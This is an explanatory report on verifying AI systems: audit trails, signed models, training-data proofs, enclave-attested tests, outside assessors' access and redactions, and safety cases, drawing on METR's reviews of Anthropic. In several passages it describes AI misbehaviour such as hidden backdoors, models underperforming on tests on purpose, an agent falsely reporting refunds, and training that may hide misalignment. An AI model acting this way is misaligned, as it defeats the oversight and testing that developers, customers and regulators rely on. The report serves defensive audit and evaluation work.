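The proposal is meant for internal reviewers, outside auditors and regulators, but each organisation decides who may search its trail. Access should be legitimate and should itself be recorded. Companies don't have to show each other their whole trail. For example, the company that licenses out the language model could publish a signed pointer to one of its entries, with the model's version and hash, and the provider's auditor could check the link without seeing anything else.

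The Brown group built an open-source Python library, which it describes as a proof of concept. The library plugs into a widely used training library from Hugging Face, registers datasets, records hashes of live requests and responses, and has a command-line form for approvals, waivers and attestations. It can also check that nobody has altered the file. The group worked through two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, but reports no trial in a real organisation and no measurement of the extra computing required. Probably the most important open question is therefore whether a busy manager would write down the true reason for a waiver.

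*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks on AI systems into controls, which establish accountability and traceability, and tests, which provide evidence of how the system behaves. An audit trail is a control. If the provider enters a false score on the day of the test, the trail will preserve it.

### Signed model files

After a developer releases a model, a signature lets anyone running a copy check that it matches the release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signer's software hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can hash their own copy and check it against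 the list, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

Whoever signs a model can use a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to anyone who logs in to a given account. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid login from a trusted provider is enough to prove identity, so a thief who takes over the account can sign models as its owner. Sigstore records every certificate in a public log, where the owner can find any they didn't request.

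NVIDIA signs each version of its published models in the OpenSSF format, and IBM gives instructions for checking the signatures on its Granite models. Signing a model takes one command, and checking its signature takes another.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key or account signed these exact files. It doesn't show how the model was made or how well it works, and a model with a hidden backdoor would still pass the check. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the format. The signature would then show who made a claim about the data, which is useful in a dispute, but the claim could still be false. A signature is even less useful to the shop, because the refund agent runs on the provider's computers and the shop has no files to check.

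### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of every component in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists to see whether they use that component. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. CycloneDX treats a model as its own type of component, which can include a model card, and lists datasets separately. The AI profile of SPDX has fields for a model's type, area of use, limitations and energy consumption.

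The profile's conformance rules, set out in SPDX's *AI*, require only two statements for each AI package, both about its licence. A provider could meet those rules while leaving other fields blank and disclosing nothing about training.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a fuller list of what an inventory should contain. For each model, the list includes a hash, known limitations, training techniques and any earlier model the developer derived it from. For each dataset, it includes a hash, the origin, the methods of collection and labelling, and whether the data is sensitive. The list is voluntary. Anyone who compiles an inventory without access to a model's files should enter the hash as "unknown". The refund agent's provider would probably have to do this for a language model it reaches over the internet. The group also considered including a system's level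 of autonomy as a separate item, but decided against it.

Dataset hashes would help most when someone discovers that a public dataset contains poisoned examples, because every company with that dataset's hash in its inventory would know to investigate. But a hash only identifies the dataset that the developer named, and doesn't prove that the developer trained on it or used no other data.

### Proving what a model learned from

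A more detailed ledger doesn't close this gap by itself. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records which documents went into each training step and a code that commits the developer to the weights after that step. An auditor recomputes the code for the dataset, checks that the chain of entries is unbroken, matches the first and last weights to the starting and finished models, and looks for inconsistent scores. The ledger isn't designed to prove that each step was correct, so a developer could list harmless documents beside weights trained on quite different ones, and the records would still agree with each other.

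Retraining the model from scratch would be a much better check, but it costs as much as the original training. Even an honest repeat ends with slightly different weights, because of small variations in the hardware. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for something cheaper. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every item of training data, adds a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
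2. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't substitute a more respectable dataset afterwards.
5. The verifier samples 1% of the items from each stretch of training and tests how well the model remembered them at nearby checkpoints.
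6. The verifier looks for suspicious jumps in the weights and retrains those stretches, allowing for small differences.

The memory test relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's error on a passage from its average error on text held back from training. If the error is 3.0 on the passage and averages 3.2 on the held-back text, the memorisation score is 0.2. The score normally jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a passage and then fades, but invented checkpoints don't show that jump.

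The verifier can also use the test to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier ranks held-back passages by how much their scores rose over a stretch of training, and notes the cutoff for the bottom tenth. About 10% of any passages that the developer secretly skipped should also fall below that cutoff. If only 2% of all the declared passages do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of the declared passages.

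In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. They detected a record spliced together from two training runs, and they distinguished honestly reported stretches of training from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

Secretly added training data is much harder to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model remembers a passage that the verifier doesn't know about. Retraining the stretch that included the extra data would reveal it, but a modest amount in a few stretches can escape notice, and that may be enough to add a backdoor or train on a copyrighted book. The protocol also misses small direct edits to the weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and that data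 doesn't exist in advance. This is a serious gap for agents, since developers often train them with reinforcement learning.

The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit's earlier paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed running such checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier handles only hashes.

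### Checking the training as it happens

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking onto the developer's machine. At every training step, their software records a hash of the data and compressed fingerprints of the model before and after. It then reruns randomly chosen steps and compares the results. It signs the records and joins them into a certificate, which a verifier can follow from the starting weights to the finished model. The verifier can also ask whether a particular passage was in the training data.

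They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, repeating 1% of the training steps. For the largest model, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The software detected additions, removals and substitutions almost every time when they involved enough data to poison a model. It therefore detected the additions that Choi and colleagues' memory tests miss.

The chance of catching a developer who cheats depends on how many training steps the developer falsifies. If the software has a 1% chance of repeating each step, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false steps is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is about 10% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through training. A developer who falsified only one step would probably go undetected unless the software repeated far more steps, which would take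 more computation.

The 19% figure was measured on a working version whose guarantee is weaker than that of the mathematical proof. The proof assumes a cryptographically secure link between the training program and the part that checks it. To save time, the working version instead uses a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's own machine, and assumes that the developer can't forge, extract or modify it. A dishonest developer would have the program and plenty of time to study it.

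Even so, certificates like this could show how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, which no company in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed. They would reveal exact copies, but a developer could still train on reworded versions of the questions, which a search for the originals would miss.

Zero-knowledge proofs could give stronger assurance, because they let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. In one scheme, ZkAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for other calculations on the same hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, reports that researchers are beginning to build prototypes for proofs of training. Producing these proofs is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a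 second for each training step of a model with 10 million weights, and their own largest model is 200 times that size. *ZKPROV* (2025) attempts less, proving that a model's training used a particular approved dataset without verifying the whole training process.

None of these methods tests whether the training data suits the agent's job. Even with a flawless proof that its refund agent learned from a clothing retailer's conversations, the food shop would still have an agent trained to handle refunds for clothes.

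### Running tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to produce test results that neither the developer nor the tester can alter:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
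2. The enclave starts from publicly available code and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both, which the auditor and the developer check.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and the enclave publishes it in a log.
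5. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they receive a signed statement with each answer, confirming that it came from the model with that result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype was slow and expensive because the enclave could not use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs these models. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor matches the ordinary processor. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors with built-in enclaves.

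They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the 7.5-point difference is a good reason not to treat their results as interchangeable.

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The parties can repeat a test on several manufacturers' chips to make the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of those chips could leak the model or the test questions.

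Within those limits, an enclave would stop the provider of the refund agent from inventing a score or using one model's score to sell another. It wouldn't detect a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, or improve a poor test. If the provider had run its 2,000 requests in an enclave, the shop could be confident that the agent got 1,960 of them right, but only with a simulated payment system that always responded immediately.

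## What outside assessors are allowed to see

An enclave can certify a test score, but it takes people to choose better questions, follow up a strange answer or ask an engineer why the team skipped a test. What these assessors find depends on what the developer lets them see. So far, developers have mostly decided this themselves, one agreement at a time. The most detailed agreements involve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

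### Three levels of access

A developer can give an assessor use of the model, information about it, and time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. They designed the levels for testing dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, but the levels are useful for other questions too.

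| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning traces; switch off safety filters; try earlier checkpoints and a version without training to refuse | Broad topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
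| AL2 | Train the model further on chosen data; see the probability it gave each word; change how it picks words | Tool settings; how it ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal calculations; examine the safety filters separately | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; which employees can use what | More than 20 working days |

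AL1 access can show that a model is able to do a particular harmful thing, because one clear example is enough, but it can't settle whether the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain input sets off. If the refund agent approved every claim that mentioned one particular order code, an assessor could send it 100,000 requests without including that code.

With AL2 access, an assessor can also measure how likely a model is to take a bad step in a given situation. Suppose the payment system has stopped responding and the refund agent's next word will be either "check" or "retry", with a 1 in 10,000 chance of "retry". An assessor who can see the probabilities can read that figure directly, while one who can only run the agent needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing "retry" at least once. But an assessor with AL2 access still can't tell whether the developer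 reported its own tests fairly. The developer describes its methods without handing over the transcripts, so it could have run a test five times and published only the best result.

An assessor with AL3 access can compare the published results with the full internal reports, but still can't tell whether the model has some dangerous tendency that nobody knows how to look for. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Reading every number inside a model doesn't help much if nobody knows which ones indicate a problem.

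Under AL3, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers while the assessor works through a controlled connection. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside assessor who had tried this depth of access on a closed model. That may have changed in November, when OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, analyse the internals of its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms.

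Developers can give assessors deep access to a model but little information about it, or the reverse. Each can only partly make up for the other. A backdoor is very hard to find by prompting, even for someone who has read all the documentation, and a thick file of documents is little use to an assessor with a week to read it. Models that anyone can download are an extreme case, because an assessor working alone can inspect the weights but has none of the developer's internal records. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, evaluated one such model, DeepSeek-R1, in 2025 without the company's involvement.

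A shop with a trial account for the refund agent can prompt it roughly as AL1 allows, but gets almost none of the information that AL1 includes. The shop could still find the double payments if it thought to connect the agent to a slow payment system.

### Time and interviews

Charnock and colleagues take the 20-working-day figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Assessors often get much less. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week, so those reviews were too short to meet AL1. An assessor with one to three weeks can run existing tests and try the obvious attacks, but can rarely design a new test or work out why one failed. A longer review can delay the release. It also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one the assessor studied.

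Employees also know things that assessors can't learn from the documents or the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read unredacted drafts and then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls. By the time of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, the reviewers had answers to more than two dozen questions.

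Employees can be wrong or describe things too favorably. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has an agreement with OpenAI that addresses this. Mowshowitz quotes the rule that Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps unconfirmed claims from staff out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block an accurate account that Apollo can't otherwise prove. Apollo's main protection is that it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

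### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried out a common process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, so it examined each company as a whole and didn't wait for anyone to release a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how it worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning traces. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.
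2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could remove or anonymise the rest.
4. METR wrote one public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

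The final report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. The agreements gave companies no veto, an improvement on earlier ones that had required METR to submit some reports to companies for approval.

METR openly acknowledges the pilot's limits. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave silently for any reason. A report on four companies would therefore look the same whether or not a fifth had dropped out after seeing its private results. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were left out without notice to the reader.

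METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected what it wrote. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but customers and regulators would want the comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

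### Access to transcripts and checkpoints

In October 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to work with it on evidence about loss of control. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It would also analyse whether the developer's own agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

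Assessors want more than the finished model because training can stop a problem from appearing in tests without fixing it elsewhere. Suppose testers notice that an agent sometimes reports refunds it never made. The developer trains it on examples of accurate reports, and the false ones stop appearing in tests. The training may have fixed the problem everywhere, or only in situations that resemble the tests. An assessor who sees only the final model, on similar tests, can't tell which happened. Checkpoints from before and after the training, along with transcripts of the agent's work inside the company, would let the assessor check whether the false reports continued somewhere else.

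Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved some way towards this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members get company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

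OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a month later. It gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what the assessment needs. METR's agreement concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and records from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour, and it chooses what to investigate within the agreed limits. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

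The difference between an employee's access and an outside assessor's matters most when the assessor doesn't yet know what to ask for. An employee who finds an odd result can usually look at the related files, but an assessor with access to only one training run may never learn that the same thing happened in another.

### Why developers hold back

Some of the developers' worries are well founded. The word probabilities that help an assessor measure a rare behaviour can also help an attacker work out a model's size and architecture. A skilled attacker with access to a model's internal calculations might recover some of its weights. Assessors who probe safeguards produce a list of ways around them, which would be dangerous if it leaked. An assessor who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

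Charnock and colleagues think existing precautions can deal with most of the security risks of giving assessors access. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, or have assessors work on site. It can give them temporary accounts that open only the files they need, and record what they do. Other industries already use document rooms, escorts and personnel checks for outside inspectors.

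Assessors have taken precautions of their own. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR logs slips and near misses.

These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, and says it spent more on security afterwards. Both incidents were minor, but an assessor that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an obvious target.

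Giving outside assessors access is a burden on the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, find documents and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person, so the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate everything afresh.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evidence for a finding may itself be a trade secret. To show that a developer's models are improving unusually fast, an assessor may need to explain which training methods caused the improvement, and competitors would want that information. Working on-site protects the information while the assessor studies it, but not when the assessor publishes the evidence.

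### Redactions and how readers learn of them

Most agreements let the developer remove passages from the published report, but they differ in what the assessor can then tell the reader.

| Assessment | What the developer could remove | What the assessor could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Passages in Anthropic's own report | Whether the reasons were good and whether the missing passages mattered |
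| METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on them |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

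In the 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between Anthropic and METR. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about differences between models, which Anthropic did. Simply listing what was redacted can also help. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato told readers that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces and some background to an interim report, and that none had changed the conclusions.

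Redactions went much further in the study of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held around fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

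The assessment with some of the deepest access gave readers a conclusion but only a minority of the best evidence for it. Deeper access will probably keep having this effect, because an assessor who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The table of redactions shows readers how much they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't use it to check that judgement.

Private access can still correct a misleading impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged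 that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the estimate was.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evidence about risk should be public for now. An accountant can give a short verdict because the profession has agreed what sound accounts look like. No such standard exists for loss of control over AI, and other researchers need to see and debate the evidence before anyone can write one. In response to such demands, Anthropic says that assessors can share evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf, and that some information would help malicious actors or competitors. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details of a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold the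 size of its effect, unless competitors could infer from the size alone where to look.

### Who the assessors depend on

The more readers have to take an assessor's word, the more its independence matters, and funding is the easiest part of that independence to check. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from other donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. The companies it assesses give it large amounts of free model use, which METR says it needs for evaluations, research and engineering.

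Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

In these arrangements the developer chooses its own assessors. Anthropic sensibly says they should have expertise and hold no equity in the company, but it also decides who meets those criteria. It has picked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

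Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

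The argument about authority seems stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily and could end it. METR's account of its pilot supports Gyges here, because METR made concessions to preserve relationships even though it took no fee. An assessor that refuses companies' money avoids one kind of pressure, but it still needs them to grant access next time. METR's findings still have value. A company that expelled its assessor after a bad report would attract considerable attention, and METR has published things that its hosts must have disliked. But this protection depends on publicity, so it works poorly if a company can end the arrangement quietly.

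Confidentiality also restricts what assessors can say outside their reports, so the outsiders who know most about a company are less free than others to discuss it. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them.

There may also be too few assessors. METR lists 27 technical staff, and the six with access to Anthropic are more than a fifth of them. METR is also assessing OpenAI, reviewing risk reports, testing new models before release and investigating incidents. Rules that keep each company's secrets within a small group make it harder to move people between these jobs. Hiring is probably difficult, because frontier developers often want to employ the same people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them. Money seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about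 $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

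## How evidence is turned into agreement that a system is sound

Two assessors with the same access to a developer's models and files can still disagree about whether a system is safe enough to use. Access gives them evidence, but someone has to explain why the evidence supports a conclusion, and others may find the explanation weak. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write this explanation down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A few AI developers have begun to write something similar.

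### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. An argument connects the claim to test results, design records and other supporting evidence, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. The argument also relies on assumptions, which it does not show to be true.

Suppose the shop asks the refund agent's provider to show that the agent makes a wrong payment in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. They first have to agree on what "wrong" means. In the provider's original test, the agent misjudged 40 of 2,000 requests. If refunds that the policy didn't allow count as wrong payments, even a few among those 40 would mean the agent has already failed. So they decide that this claim covers only payments sent twice, to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, and deal with errors of judgement under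 a separate claim.

The limit is a business decision. If the shop makes 300 refunds a day, an agent right at the limit would make about one wrong payment a month. Tests can help show whether the agent stays within the limit, but only the shop can decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

The case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| With the payment system working normally, the agent makes a wrong payment in fewer than one in 10,000 runs | 30,000 test runs without a wrong payment | The test requests resemble real ones |
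| A slow payment system doesn't cause double payments | The payment system rejects a second request with the same refund number; it rejected all 500 deliberate repeats | Any two runs that handle the same refund use the same number |
| The shop is using the agent that the provider tested | Matching version records | The language model's supplier hasn't changed the January version |

A critic can now point to the part that looks weak. For example, if a customer writes in twice, two runs may handle the same refund. If each run makes up its own refund number, the payment system will treat the requests as different refunds and pay both.

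### How many tests are enough

The figure of 30,000 comes from a short calculation. If an agent makes a wrong payment in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs contain no wrong payment is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an agent at the limit of one in 10,000, that chance is 37% after 10,000 runs and 5% after 30,000. So if 30,000 runs contain no wrong payment, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit.

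Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* runs without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. (The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20, because a 5% chance is one in 20.) Even if the original 2,000 runs had no wrong payments of this kind, they would show only that the rate was below about one in 670, which is 15 times the limit.

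Allowing for a single wrong payment makes the test much longer, at about 47,400 runs. The provider has to choose the plan before starting, because otherwise it could keep adding runs and stop whenever the results looked good. The shop should also ask how many versions the provider tested. An agent right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a provider that tested 20 such agents could expect one to pass.

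The assumption that the tests resemble real use matters more than any of this. Suppose the live payment system stalls on one request in 200, nothing blocks repeated requests, and the agent pays twice in a tenth of those cases. It would then pay twice in one of every 2,000 runs, five times the limit. A test of 30,000 runs on a payment system that never stalls would find none of these double payments.

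Testing for stalls takes little work once someone has thought of them. Stalls affect only one request in 200, so the agent would have to pay twice in at least 2% of them to reach the limit on wrong payments through stalls alone. By the rule of three, 150 stalled tests without a double payment would rule that out with 95% confidence. But a rate just below 2% would still use up almost the whole limit, leaving little room for other kinds of wrong payment, so it is better to have the payment system reject repeated requests.

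### The survey of 16 employees

Such an argument is much harder to make when nobody can count the failures. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's series of risk reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards work. In the pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the pilot and agreed. Anthropic then planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each new model.

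One section of the February 2026 report covered the danger that AI might automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic argued that AI research was the field it understood best and would serve as an early indicator for other fields. Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk that it or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

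The evidence for the middle step was thin. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with it:

- The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was zero.
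- Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. It didn't contact those who had given the reassuring answer.
- Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it for "ruling out" a higher level of risk, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards lower answers.

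METR also found that even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. And Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields, such as biology.

In its summary of the review, published in May, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed anyway because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field.

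The review led to one expected correction, to the sentence about the survey, and METR published a second version of the review to account for it. Both versions include the larger objections. METR recommended a bigger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that would change earlier, such as how efficiently its researchers were turning computing power into better models.

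### The early warning threshold

In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had also rewritten the threshold meant to give early warning. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the new threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

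Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's private estimate of just under two.

Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included.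 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The comparison period also affects the answer. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Suppose the index had been rising by an average of 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a factor of 1.9. If the threshold instead refers to the company's fastest earlier sustained rate, and that was 12 points a year, the factor is only about 1.6.

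The second condition is even harder to check. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another about AI's share.

People came to different conclusions. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that the true factor was about two, and the team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted study, concluded from METR's public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing that same week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

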